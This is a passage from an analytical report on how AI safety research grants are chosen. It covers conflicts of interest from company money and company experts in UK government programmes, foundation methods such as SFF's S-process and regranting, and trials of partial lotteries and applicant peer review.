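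AISI could have settled the question by stating in the announcement that no adviser took part in selection, or that Bengio had withdrawn from LawZero's case. The advisers' influence on research priorities is harder to remove, because experts tend to consider their own work important. AISI did publish its priorities before applications came in, so every applicant could at least see them.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

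Four of the project's backers are large AI or cloud companies. Amazon and Anthropic were partners at the launch in July 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million fund. Some of the companies' support is non-cash, such as computing from Amazon Web Services.

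OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its funding does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of already-vetted projects that the round can support. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the grant.

The timing makes this plausible. Full proposals were due in October 2025, and OpenAI announced its contribution the following February. If AISI had already ranked the proposals and nobody changed the ranking afterwards, the new money could only fund more projects from further down the list. At the average grant of £450,000, it would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. AISI could show that the ranking came first by publishing the dates when it fixed the ranking and when OpenAI made its offer.

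OpenAI's statement doesn't cover the other companies, and Anthropic and Amazon were backers before anyone applied. They could also have scored applications themselves, since UK AISI's guidance allowed every funder to do so. The published record doesn't show whether any company did, and AISI hasn't explained which funders scored applications or whether their scores affected only their own money. A company could have had good reasons to score proposals, such as checking whether it had the computing power a project needed, but it could also have used its scores to avoid paying for research that might embarrass it.

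The project's venture capital creates a different conflict. A for-profit applicant may receive equity investment instead of a grant. An investor that scores these applications has a financial reason to prefer research that will sell, and may also learn the plans of companies that compete with its existing investments. Ordinary commercial investors have the same incentive, but they don't usually help run a government programme. AISI could let investors see only the for-profit applications that its panel has already approved.

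Backers might also benefit from the results. Grantees keep their intellectual property, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can sub-license to others. AISI doesn't explain in its public answers whether companies in the coalition can get a sub-licence. This may matter little in practice, since most academic grantees will probably publish their results anyway, and the programme is partly meant to produce safety research that companies will use.

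### A Google DeepMind executive as chair

In the UK's Fundamental AI Research Lab call, the possible conflict of interest comes from company expertise rather than company money. In March 2026 the government offered up to £40 million over six years for a lab to tackle basic weaknesses in AI, such as hallucinations and unpredictable reasoning. The call covers AI research in general, but it is relevant to safety because more predictable systems would also be safer. According to the UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, the chair of the review panel was Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the government's AI ambassadors.

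The panel needed the knowledge of a senior company researcher because UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* call asks for research in areas that commercial AI labs are not currently pursuing, and few academics know what those labs are working on. But the call also asks the new lab to attract investment from leading AI companies, which could include Google DeepMind, the chair's employer. Bidders had to show that they could secure industrial partners, so some may already have had links to Google DeepMind.

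UKRI's conflict rules include a check on whether an assessor's organisation is a partner in the project. This check would have worked less well than usual because applicants to this call could not list project partners at the first stage. They could describe existing partnerships in the text, so a careful official could still find a link to Google DeepMind by reading each application for it. There was little time to do this, with about two weeks between the deadline and the interviews on 16 and 17 April.

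EPSRC's ordinary rules limit a chair's influence. Members declare their interests and normally leave while the panel discusses affected proposals, and according to UKRI's *Evolving and upholding fairness in peer review*, an EPSRC representative oversees the meeting. The panel makes recommendations to EPSRC, which makes the decisions. A chair can still influence the result by choosing who speaks first and by summing up, so another member should run the discussion when the chair has a conflict.

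The published documents don't show whether Hadsell declared an interest or withdrew from any discussion. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026) sets a 30% target for the under-represented gender on the panel, but doesn't cover members' employers, which such a form isn't meant to do. According to its guidance, EPSRC records exclusions and may publish them with the meeting's outcome. Publishing them here would have answered the question without revealing anything about the unsuccessful bids.

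In June the government announced two winning labs instead of one, led by Oxford and University College London, with up to £60 million between them (DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*). Each lab initially gets around £8 million, and UKRI planned an assessment in autumn 2026 before releasing the rest. Conflict checks matter more at that assessment than at the initial selection, because more money depends on it and the labs should have named their industrial partners by then.

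### Should companies be involved?

The strongest argument for company money is that good proposals otherwise go unfunded. Without OpenAI's money, AISI might not have funded the last 12 or so winners. Those proposals are probably almost as good as the ones just above them, because reviewers can't reliably separate the 48th-best proposal from the 60th. Another argument, based on fairness, is that companies that profit from creating a risk should help pay to reduce it instead of leaving the cost to taxpayers. Company researchers also often know which problems appear in the most advanced models before outsiders do.

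The main argument against company funding is that a company can shape research without interfering in any decision. It gains from work that makes its models safe enough to sell, and may lose from work suggesting that nobody should build the next model yet. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid the second kind of work without anyone asking them to. AISI also has other reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, since it advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. A programme that gets a fifth of its budget from one company may find it awkward to fund that company's harshest critics.

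These arguments apply differently to money and expertise. Company money that arrives after the ranking, with no conditions, can do little harm to that round's selection, but it could affect later rounds if the funder starts to depend on it. A funder could reduce that dependence by asking companies to commit several years in advance, so that they can't withdraw after an award they dislike. Company experts can affect a ranking immediately. On sensitive proposals, the funder could restrict them to factual advice and still use most of what they know.

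Outsiders could judge the danger much better if AISI published which funders paid for each project and whether any funder declined to pay for a proposal the panel recommended. With enough projects that test companies' own models, these records would show whether the companies consistently avoided funding them. Publishing the number of recusals at each stage would also help, and a funder can do this without naming anyone.

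The funder could also test for bias among reviewers. Before a round begins, someone independent could mark the proposals whose results might harm an AI company's business. One reviewer with company ties and one without would then score every proposal. If scores from reviewers with and without ties differed more on the marked proposals than on the rest, company ties would be a likely reason. Another possible reason is that company staff know of real flaws in those projects.

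A single round could detect only a fairly large bias. Suppose 30 of 101 proposals are marked, and the gap between the two reviewers' scores varies by about 1 point from one proposal to the next. Chance alone could make the average gap for marked proposals differ from the average for the others by up to about 0.4 points. On a five-point scale, a smaller bias could still decide many awards near the funding line, so the funder would need to combine several rounds. The test would also miss critical projects that researchers never proposed because they expected companies to dislike them. To find those, the funder could survey researchers anonymously about which ideas they had held back and why.

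## How foundations choose what to fund

A private foundation answers mainly to its donor, so it can let one person choose the grants, back a project that most of its advisers dislike, or change its plans halfway through a call. A government funder can rarely do any of these. Foundations that fund AI safety research use this freedom differently. At Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, programme officers investigate each proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an algorithm to combine several advisers' choices, and other funders give a budget to individuals or small committees.

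### Programme officers at Coefficient Giving

A foundation's programme officers each specialise in one field and investigate possible grants in it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes this process for technical AI safety research. The foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, typically on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Staff then asked the promising ones for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. They expected to need only these and a short video call for a small grant, but wanted to talk through their main doubts for a larger one. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

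These conversations are the biggest difference from panel review. A panel member who doubts that an experiment will work gives it a low score, and the applicant may never hear why. A programme officer with the same doubt can ask the applicant about it, and a good answer can save the proposal. The foundation also told some applicants to revise and resubmit their expression of interest, and kept the form open for three more months so that they could. But relying on conversations gives an advantage to applicants who talk well, and the outcome depends a lot on what the officer already knows.

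The foundation listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list leaned towards those its evaluators knew. It was especially keen on eight of them, including tests of whether AI systems could escape human control. Programme officers can back an unusual idea without persuading a committee, but this call set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual research on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

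The method wasn't especially fast either. It took about four months if an applicant spent the six weeks the foundation recommended on writing a full proposal, while the Alignment Project planned to take eight to ten weeks from its first deadline to its decisions. But the foundation assessed applications as they arrived, so nobody had to wait for a deadline, and it hoped to speed up some grants for expenses such as computing.

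The call's page gives neither the number of applications nor the total amount awarded, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate from it. This omission is more regrettable because the foundation described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding.

Newer calls still start with a short form. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* (2026) asks for at most 500 words. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy RFP* lists strategic judgement, cost-effectiveness and project risks among the foundation's criteria for AI governance proposals. "Project risks" may cover harm caused by the work itself, which none of the Alignment Project's criteria addresses. The foundation also said it might pass promising proposals to other funders, which could save applicants from starting a new application elsewhere.

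Programme officers also seek out projects themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a placement with one of them, lists as tasks interviewing outside experts, writing up neglected problems and pitching those problems to researchers who might work on them. This helps when nobody has proposed an important project. It also means that some grantees had the foundation's interest before they wrote a proposal.

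### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which organisations to support. Tallinn developed its method, the S-process, with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the fund's document *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because the software shows where the money would go under different assumptions.

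SFF and its funder invite a group of recommenders to evaluate the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given the money already allocated to that applicant. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar, never rises, and reaches zero where more money would be useless. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the funder wants to rely on each.

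The algorithm then distributes the budget in small steps. The recommenders take turns, and each gives the next slice to the applicant who is highest on their own curves at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders then discuss their disagreements, change their curves and run the simulation again. The funder can still adjust the amounts afterwards.

Suppose a funder has $400,000, trusts recommenders A and B equally, and lets them take turns giving away $100,000 at a time. The applicants are a testing lab, a team that builds benchmarks, and a theorist with an odd idea. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third $100,000 given to each applicant.

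| Applicant | Recommender A | Recommender B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10, 8, 3 | 6, 5, 2 | 8, 6.5, 2.5 |
| Benchmark team | 7, 6, 2 | 7, 5, 2 | 7, 5.5, 2 |
| Theorist | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 2 | 4.5, 4, 1 |

1. A gives $100,000 to the lab, which A values at 10.
2. B gives $100,000 to the theorist, at 9.
3. A chooses the lab again, because its second $100,000 is worth 8 to A and the benchmark team's first is worth 7.
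4. B chooses the theorist again, at 8 against 7 for the benchmark team.

The lab and the theorist get $200,000 each, although A thinks the theorist's work is worthless. If the funder had used the average values instead, the four best slices would have been worth 8, 7, 6.5 and 5.5, so the lab and the benchmark team would have received $200,000 each and the theorist nothing.

The benchmark team gets nothing under the current budget because, although recommenders A and B both think well of it, it is neither's favourite. With another $200,000, A and B would each give it $100,000.

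B's enthusiasm helps the theorist only because B ranks the theorist first. Doubling all of B's numbers would not change the grants, since the algorithm only compares those numbers with one another. The grants do depend on how much the funder trusts B. If the funder gave B one turn out of four, the theorist would get $100,000, the benchmark team $100,000 and the lab $200,000.

Recommenders can try to cheat. If A and B both rank the lab first, A can pretend to care little about it, let B pay, and save A's own turns for something else. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, Habryka gave this as a reason for letting the funder decide last, after seeing whose reasoning was honest and careful. *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the announcement of a new platform that Habryka runs, describes another remedy, in which people who want to fund the same project split its cost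 in proportion to how much each is giving away.

### What SFF funded in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million. Six of the twelve recommenders worked in the main track, three in a freedom track concerned with preventing concentrations of power, and three in a fairness track concerned with helping disadvantaged people.

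The funder's trust made a big difference to the results. SFF had expected the freedom track's three recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, about 41% of the total. The fairness track's three recommenders directed $1.8 million. An artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves directed a further $3.58 million, so SFF does give average opinion some weight.

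Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 drew all their money from a single track. This fits SFF's stated aim of funding things that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than things everyone likes. Recommenders can also publicly disown a recommendation, though this does not give them a veto. Two recommendations are marked as disowned, including one of $667,000 to the company Ovelle Bio that at least two recommenders disowned.

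The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can reuse the same curves to advise other donors. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it simulated how the recommenders would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. The testing organisation METR would have received $220,000 more in the smaller case and $1.21 million more in the larger.

A full round takes six to eight months, so SFF also pays out some money early through Speculation Grants. Trusted individuals called speculators approve these, and most applicants hear back within about a month. By the time of the 2025 announcement, organisations on the final list had received about $6.74 million this way. About $0.59 million of that (9%) exceeded what the recommenders later thought those organisations should get. The true excess is probably higher, because this figure leaves out any organisation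 that received a Speculation Grant but no recommendation.

Applicants also normally enter a funding round by getting a Speculation Grant. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had one, although recommenders could add others. Speculators therefore do SFF's first screening, using their personal judgement.

### Complaints about SFF

Applicants and recommenders both find SFF's process hard work. Chen, who applied in 2026, called it the most complicated application process he had seen. Habryka complained that applicants must repeat answers across several forms and, to request a Speculation Grant, explain why they need money quickly even if they don't. Still, Chen praised SFF's unrestricted grants, and Habryka remained proud of its method.

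Recommenders have too little time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after the first filter, and that SFF expected recommenders to spend 30 hours. That is less than nine minutes per application, even with no time for meetings. Mowshowitz sometimes spent several times as long and thought the process was clearly breaking down, but still judged it positively overall. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), another recommender from that round called the process slow and bad for both sides, and guessed that its grants achieved over half the value a better system could get from the same budget.

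The manager of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) replied to that post, and the fund's rules already address part of the complaint. SFF says recommenders only have to skim each application that received a Speculation Grant, because their time is limited. So Habryka's description of a fund that wants every recommender to read everything is somewhat unfair. But skimming 200 applications still takes hours that a specialist could spend on 20. Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the same process, lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know.

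Habryka also objects to the organisers' power. He told Chen that SFF had suddenly stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations in 2026, delaying money for about 25 of them. His guesses at the total ranged from $3 million to $10 million. Habryka founded the rival platform and Mowshowitz earns fees there as an evaluator, so both have a stake in it. Their complaints about workload are still credible, because *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender, makes similar ones and Mowshowitz also defends SFF.

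### Regrantors and small committees

Regranting gives individuals a budget and lets them award grants without a vote. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, lists Manifund as a platform where regrantors direct their own pools of money to projects. SFF's speculators have a similar role. The main attraction of regranting is speed. Manifund's *Find funding fast* (2026) notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide while others confirm within days.

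Regranting also gives unusual ideas a better chance of being funded. If ten regrantors each have a 10% chance of liking a strange proposal and judge it independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them funds it. If the same ten people formed a committee that needed six votes to approve a grant, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each of ten regrantors independently has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger, a dangerous proposal also has a 65% chance of finding someone to pay for it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A sensible compromise is to let a single regrantor approve ordinary projects, but let colleagues block a grant when they can point to a specific danger.

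A small committee pools more knowledge than a single regrantor and can still act quickly. The best-known example in AI safety is the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers award donors' money to individuals and small projects. The directory describes its application process as relatively straightforward and open all year. In 2026, the fund's managers planned to send its remaining balance through Lightcone Commons, so applicants should check whether the fund still takes proposals directly.

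Lightcone Commons resembles both SFF and regranting. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 in a year can join as a funder and choose which evaluators to follow. Applicants answer four questions. The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due about two months later. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that goes through them and the platform takes 3%, with lower fees for large donors. At the full rates, a $20 million round would cost donors an extra $1 million in fees, including $400,000 for evaluators. Paying evaluators this way could attract better ones, but it also rewards them for recommending what donors already want to fund.

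### Calls that resemble a research council's

Some foundations stay closer to the usual academic model. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call had a fixed deadline of 17 May and offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million or from $1 million to over $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*). It defined the subject in advance and asked for research projects, whereas most of SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support of an organisation.

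Schmidt Sciences also helps fund a $10 million call for proposals on risks from interactions among many AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the smaller grants suit pilot studies and the larger ones suit more ambitious collaborations. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofit institutes anywhere can apply, and grantees may not spend the money on lobbying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists a deadline of 8 August 2026, with decisions in the autumn.

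University researchers know how large a project to plan because the grant sizes are set in advance. These calls suit an established research group better than someone who needs $20,000 for computing next week.

### Comparison with government panels

| | Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | SFF | Regranting | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 300 words | several forms | varies | up to 1,200 words |
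| Time to a decision | about two months from the full proposal | six to eight months per round; about a month for a Speculation Grant | days at the quickest | eight to ten weeks planned from the first deadline |
| Whom an unusual idea must convince | programme staff | one recommender whom the funder trusts | one regrantor | Research Sponsors, a panel and a board |

SFF may put as much effort into selection as a government funder does. If twelve recommenders each worked 30 hours, they would have 360 hours in total, or nearly two hours for each of 200 applications. That is slightly more than the volunteers who screened the Systemic Safety Grants had. SFF divides its hours among many more readers, which helps an applicant find a supporter but leaves each reader little time to check details.

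Conflicts of interest are at least as common in foundations, since they draw on the same small field. SFF's recommenders disclose their ties at the start of a round, and the others can vote on whether to recuse them. The 2025 results suggest that this can work. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were recommenders in the main track. The institute received $1.6 million, but 97% of it came through the freedom track, where neither was a recommender. Outsiders can see this only because SFF publishes the amounts by track and most recommenders' names. Three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check their ties.

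Other ties are harder to remove. Habryka helped design the S-process, and SFF recommended $1.3 million for his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2025. When the Long-Term Future Fund planned to move its money to Lightcone Commons, Habryka and at least one of the fund's staff were due to serve as evaluators there. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver removes a financial motive, but evaluators could still favour people they know.

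Foundations also give few reasons for their decisions. Habryka told Chen that Coefficient Giving now rarely publishes write-ups that outsiders can check, although its predecessors had won donors' trust by explaining their reasoning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets recommenders publish their own assessments but doesn't require it, and it says rejected applicants get no feedback. AISI, a government funder, didn't give individual feedback on rejected expressions of interest either.

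SFF generally doesn't track what organisations do after a grant. It has years of records showing which grants had one enthusiastic supporter and which had broad support, so it could compare the two groups' results five years later to test whether backing a single recommender's favourite works. For now, the case for backing such favourites rests mostly on the theory that a few great successes can make up for many failures.

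### What a public body could copy

A public funder must treat applicants equally, but it can still let individual panel members use their own judgement. AISI could announce that each member of a ten-person panel may choose one proposal to fund regardless of its ranking, provided it passes the minimum standard and the member has no tie to the applicant. If there were 60 awards, the other 50 would go to the highest-ranked remaining proposals. Every applicant would have the same chance of being chosen by a panel member, and publishing who chose what would discourage favouritism.

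SFF's simulations of larger budgets would be even easier to copy. A panel could rank enough proposals to spend twice the money available and fix the list before anyone offers more money. Such a list would have shown which Alignment Project awards OpenAI's late contribution paid for. A panel could also record its members' objections anonymously next to each award, as SFF does.

A government funder could also use short video calls, if it gave every shortlisted applicant a call of the same length. The calls would take staff time but let applicants answer doubts that otherwise lead to low scores.

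Other foundation practices also conflict with equal treatment. Coefficient Giving warned applicants to its 2025 safety call that its standard for funding would rise as staff moved on to other work, so a proposal that would have been funded in April could be rejected in September. On 7 February 2026, it stopped taking applications for a call on AI and forecasting, and 18 days later it announced that it was closing the fund that supported the call. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). A government can also run short of money, but the applicants it rejected could reasonably demand an explanation.

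The last step of the S-process, in which the funder sees the likely winners and can then change how much each adviser counts, is the hardest to defend in a public programme. A minister with that power could favour almost anyone without openly overruling a recommendation. A public body could still use the algorithm if it fixed each adviser's share of the money before applications opened. But it would then lose the funder's check on advisers who cheat or do poor work, and would have to rely on choosing good advisers.

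## Partial lotteries and review by fellow applicants

Reviewers can usually pick out weak proposals but struggle to rank the good ones, and funders can't easily recruit more reviewers. Some funders have therefore turned to partial randomisation, which means drawing lots among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough to fund, or to distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. No dedicated AI safety funder appears to have awarded grants by either method, but UKRI is using distributed peer review for a call on explainable AI that overlaps with safety research.

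### How a partial lottery works

Reviewers first check every application against a minimum standard, and the funder rejects those that fail. Some or all of the rest enter a lottery, and the funder supports them in the order they are drawn until the money runs out.

Funders differ most in which applications they enter into the draw. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has its Fellows assess each small-grant application and enters all those that pass (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

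The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only to break ties between proposals that its panels have ranked "very close to the funding line", according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. SNSF tried this in a scheme for postdoctoral researchers between 2018 and 2020, then extended it to all its schemes (Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*). Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a procedure for drawing lots must be transparent and credible.

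The University of Leeds held a draw among the middle band of applications when it distributed money for improving its research culture. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) reports that, of 26 new applications, six met all six criteria and were funded outright, and 14 failed. The other six met five criteria and went into a draw, with only enough money left to fund one.

### Finding the proposals too close to separate

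A tie-break draw needs a rule for what counts as a tie. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, propose one based on Bayesian ranking, which works roughly as follows:

1. A statistical model uses the reviewers' scores to estimate how good each proposal is and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. The model generates thousands of plausible sets of true qualities and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's average position is its expected rank, and the range that contains most of its positions is its credible interval.
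3. The funder goes down the list of expected ranks until the budget runs out. The expected rank of the last affordable proposal is the provisional funding line.
4. Proposals whose whole interval is better than the line win, and those whose whole interval is worse lose. The others enter the draw.

Suppose the funding line is at an expected rank of 15. A proposal with an interval from 3 to 9 is funded outright, while one with an interval from 7 to 18 enters the lottery.

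Coe asks why a gap of one mark or ten should matter if a gap of 0.2 marks is too small to matter. Bayesian ranking partly answers this objection by making the size of gap that matters depend on how much the reviewers disagreed. But the funder still has to choose how wide the intervals should be, and wider intervals put more proposals into the draw.

The draw can get very large when reviewers disagree a lot. In the earlier example of 800 applications and 60 awards, with three reviewers each and a reliability of 0.4, about 20 proposals win outright and about 280 enter the draw for the other 40 places. This assumes the interval covers the middle half of a proposal's plausible ranks. With nine reviewers each, about 35 win outright and about 130 enter the draw for the other 25 places.

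The table compares the average quality of the winners under different rules, again with three reviewers per application. On its scale, 0% is a random draw among all 800 applications and 100% is perfect scoring.

| Rule | Who wins | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|
| No draw | the 60 highest scores | 63% |
| Narrow tie-break | the top 40, plus 20 drawn from the next 40 | 62% |
| Bayesian ranking | about 20 outright, plus 40 drawn from about 280 | 46% |
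| Wide draw | 60 drawn from the 480 best scores | 22% |

A narrow tie-break barely reduces the quality of the funded proposals, because the scores of those 40 proposals are a weak guide to which are better. A wide draw loses about two-thirds of the quality gained by following the scores, so it needs other benefits, possibly less bias, to justify it. "Quality" here again means the average score from a very large panel of similar reviewers, including any prejudice they share, so by this measure no draw can beat following the scores.

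### The British Academy trial

The British Academy began its partial lottery trial in 2022, with grants of up to £10,000. Applications rose from about 600 a round before the trial to over 1,100 by April 2025, and about 60% passed the threshold in each round. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed again, an application that reached the draw had about a one in three chance of an award.

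The mix of applicants and winners also changed:

| Researchers' background | Applications, before | Awards, before | Applications, after | Awards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

The draw seems to have contributed little to this change. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards rose by six percentage points, but so did their share of applications, and the two-point gap between the two shares remained. A fair draw gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so most of the remaining gap probably arose when Fellows decided who passed. The figures for Black researchers are too small and too heavily rounded to support any conclusion about their gap.

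The share of awards going to independent researchers and those outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%. The Academy reports that the number of applications from outside those places did not change, but it presumably means their share, since total applications rose by about 70%.

A comparison of the years before and after 2022 can't show that the lottery caused any of this. Universities may have cut their own small research grants, sending more people to the Academy. The mix of researchers in British universities may have changed, and AI tools have made applications easier to write.

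Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the change in applications to the small grants with the change in applications to the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships over the same period. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all the schemes equally. They found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

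This is much better evidence, but it assumes that the schemes' applicant pools would otherwise have changed in the same way. If universities cut their own small grants, for example, more people would apply to a £10,000 scheme but probably not to a fellowship, and the difference would look like an effect of the lottery. One of the three researchers also works for the Academy. The study covers only who applied, not who won or what they did afterwards.

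The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly to study the funded research. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 publications per award, but no figure for the old system.

The wide draw does let the Academy measure additionality, which funders can normally only guess at. Among applicants who passed the threshold, winners and losers differ only by chance, so the Academy can follow both groups and compare them. The comparison would not show whether a draw chooses better projects than a panel does. To test that, the Academy would have to send half of the passing applications to a panel and half to a draw.

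The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, came closer to such a test in its earlier Experiment! programme. Its jury sorted proposals into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable", so the foundation had both jury-chosen and lottery-chosen projects from the same applicant pool. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), the winners included more women, more early-career researchers and more minority subjects, although the mix of applicants stayed largely the same. Unlike at the Academy, the change in winners therefore seems to have come from how the foundation selected projects.

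### Objections to drawing lots

The simplest objection to a partial lottery is that its threshold reduces all the differences between proposals to a pass or a fail. Leeds reviewers complained that yes-or-no judgements lacked nuance. A wide draw also gives an outstanding proposal the same chance as one that barely passed. One Leeds applicant was frustrated that their proposal could lose to one that would have scored lower.

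Funders can answer most of this objection by funding the clear winners outright, as SNSF and Leeds did. For the rest, Matthias Egger, then president of SNSF's research council, argued that drawing lots between equally good projects is the fairest method because it "is blind and rules out bias". His argument is convincing only if the projects are about equally good, which depends on the funder limiting the draw to a narrow range of quality.

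Critics also fear that quality will fall, both because weaker proposals can win and because strong researchers may not bother to apply. Of the 12 Leeds applicants who answered a survey, seven said the draw had not affected their decision to apply, and three said it had counted against applying. The survey covered only people who had applied. At the British Academy, more people applied, but nobody has published a comparison of the quality of their proposals.

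Rejected applicants may find bad luck easier to accept than a bad review. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the Academy's chief executive says rejected applicants have become more accepting of the outcome. The Volkswagen Foundation had no complaints from applicants, according to DORA. Both reports rely on the funders' own accounts.

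Leeds staff compared the winners' gender, race, disability and career stage with those of the losers, and planned to run the lottery again if the draw favoured a privileged group. They didn't need to, but a redraw would have weakened the lottery, because organisers who can redraw until they like the result are again choosing the winners. A funder that wants a certain balance should instead divide the pool into groups beforehand and hold a separate draw in each.

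The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials of draws near the funding line, and concluded that there is too little evidence to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. More small pilots may not help much. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate produces only ten awards to study. Such a call could still answer questions about applicants or reviewers, of whom there are many more. But several funders would probably have to run the same experiment together to learn whether draws produce better research.

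### How distributed peer review works

Astronomers developed distributed peer review to allocate telescope time. It appeals to research funders because applicants review one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. One large UK funder has to send about ten invitations to get one review, according to the higher education site Wonkhe.

Under UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), applicants review each other's proposals. As in UKRI's AI fellowships, each team scores about eight proposals from 1 to 6, and UKRI ranks the proposals by average score. Each team nominates up to two members as reviewers. They see only proposals from other institutions, and applicants receive their comments unedited. UKRI sorts the ranked proposals into those it will prioritise, consider or reject. It may then adjust the selection to balance subjects,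 regions and types of institution.

No panel meets, and applicants can't reply to the reviews, so a reviewer's factual mistake may go uncorrected. If a team misses the review deadline without a good excuse, UKRI rejects its proposal.

### Marking rivals down

Applicants who review their competitors have a reason to score them too low, but they can gain less by doing so in larger calls. If there are 800 proposals and each applicant reads eight, an applicant just below the funding line benefits only if one of those eight is just above it. Even then, giving the rival a 1 instead of a 5 lowers an average of eight scores by only half a point. In a call with 12 proposals, eight reviews would cover most of the applicant's competitors.

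UKRI's main safeguard is to split the proposals into two pools and rank each pool separately. Applicants in one pool review only proposals from the other, so a low score can't improve the reviewer's own position. This works only if the pools don't share money, and UKRI's *Transformative sustainable AI technologies (Grant)* mentions separate budgets. If officials later moved money to the pool with the higher scores, reviewers could again gain by marking down the other pool.

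Splitting the proposals into two pools has a small drawback, because one pool may happen to contain more of the best proposals than it has awards. If a funder divided 800 proposals at random and made 30 awards in each half, about three of the best 60 would go unfunded, even with perfect scoring. With 40 proposals and ten awards, about one of the best ten would go unfunded.

Applicants could also trade favours, so UKRI's allocation method avoids pairs who review each other. Reviewers can see applicants' names but stay anonymous to them. Independent moderators look for unjustified low scores and can advise UKRI to exclude a review. UKRI may also reject the reviewer's own application. Moderators would probably miss a reviewer who gave a 3 instead of a 5 and backed it with plausible criticism. Under the two-pool system, the reviewer would gain nothing by doing this, but would also gain nothing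 by spending a day on a careful review. UKRI therefore needs moderators to catch lazy reviewing as well as cheating.

The Volkswagen Foundation used a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores before averaging. Suppose a proposal gets five 5s, two 4s and a 1. The ordinary average is 4.25, but dropping the highest and lowest scores raises it to 4.67, so the hostile reviewer has much less effect. Trimming also removes the score of a lone enthusiast, which makes it a poor choice for a funder looking for unusual ideas.

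### The UKRI and Volkswagen trials

UKRI's first trial, the fellowships on how AI is changing science, shortened assessment and decision-making by about three months, making them 53% to 65% faster than in typical UKRI calls, according to the UK Metascience Unit. Of the applicants surveyed, 84% said the process had expanded their knowledge of the field and 88% said it had improved their grant writing. Coe reports, however, that 66.2% strongly disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application. The Unit's published summary doesn't compare the winners with those a panel would have chosen.

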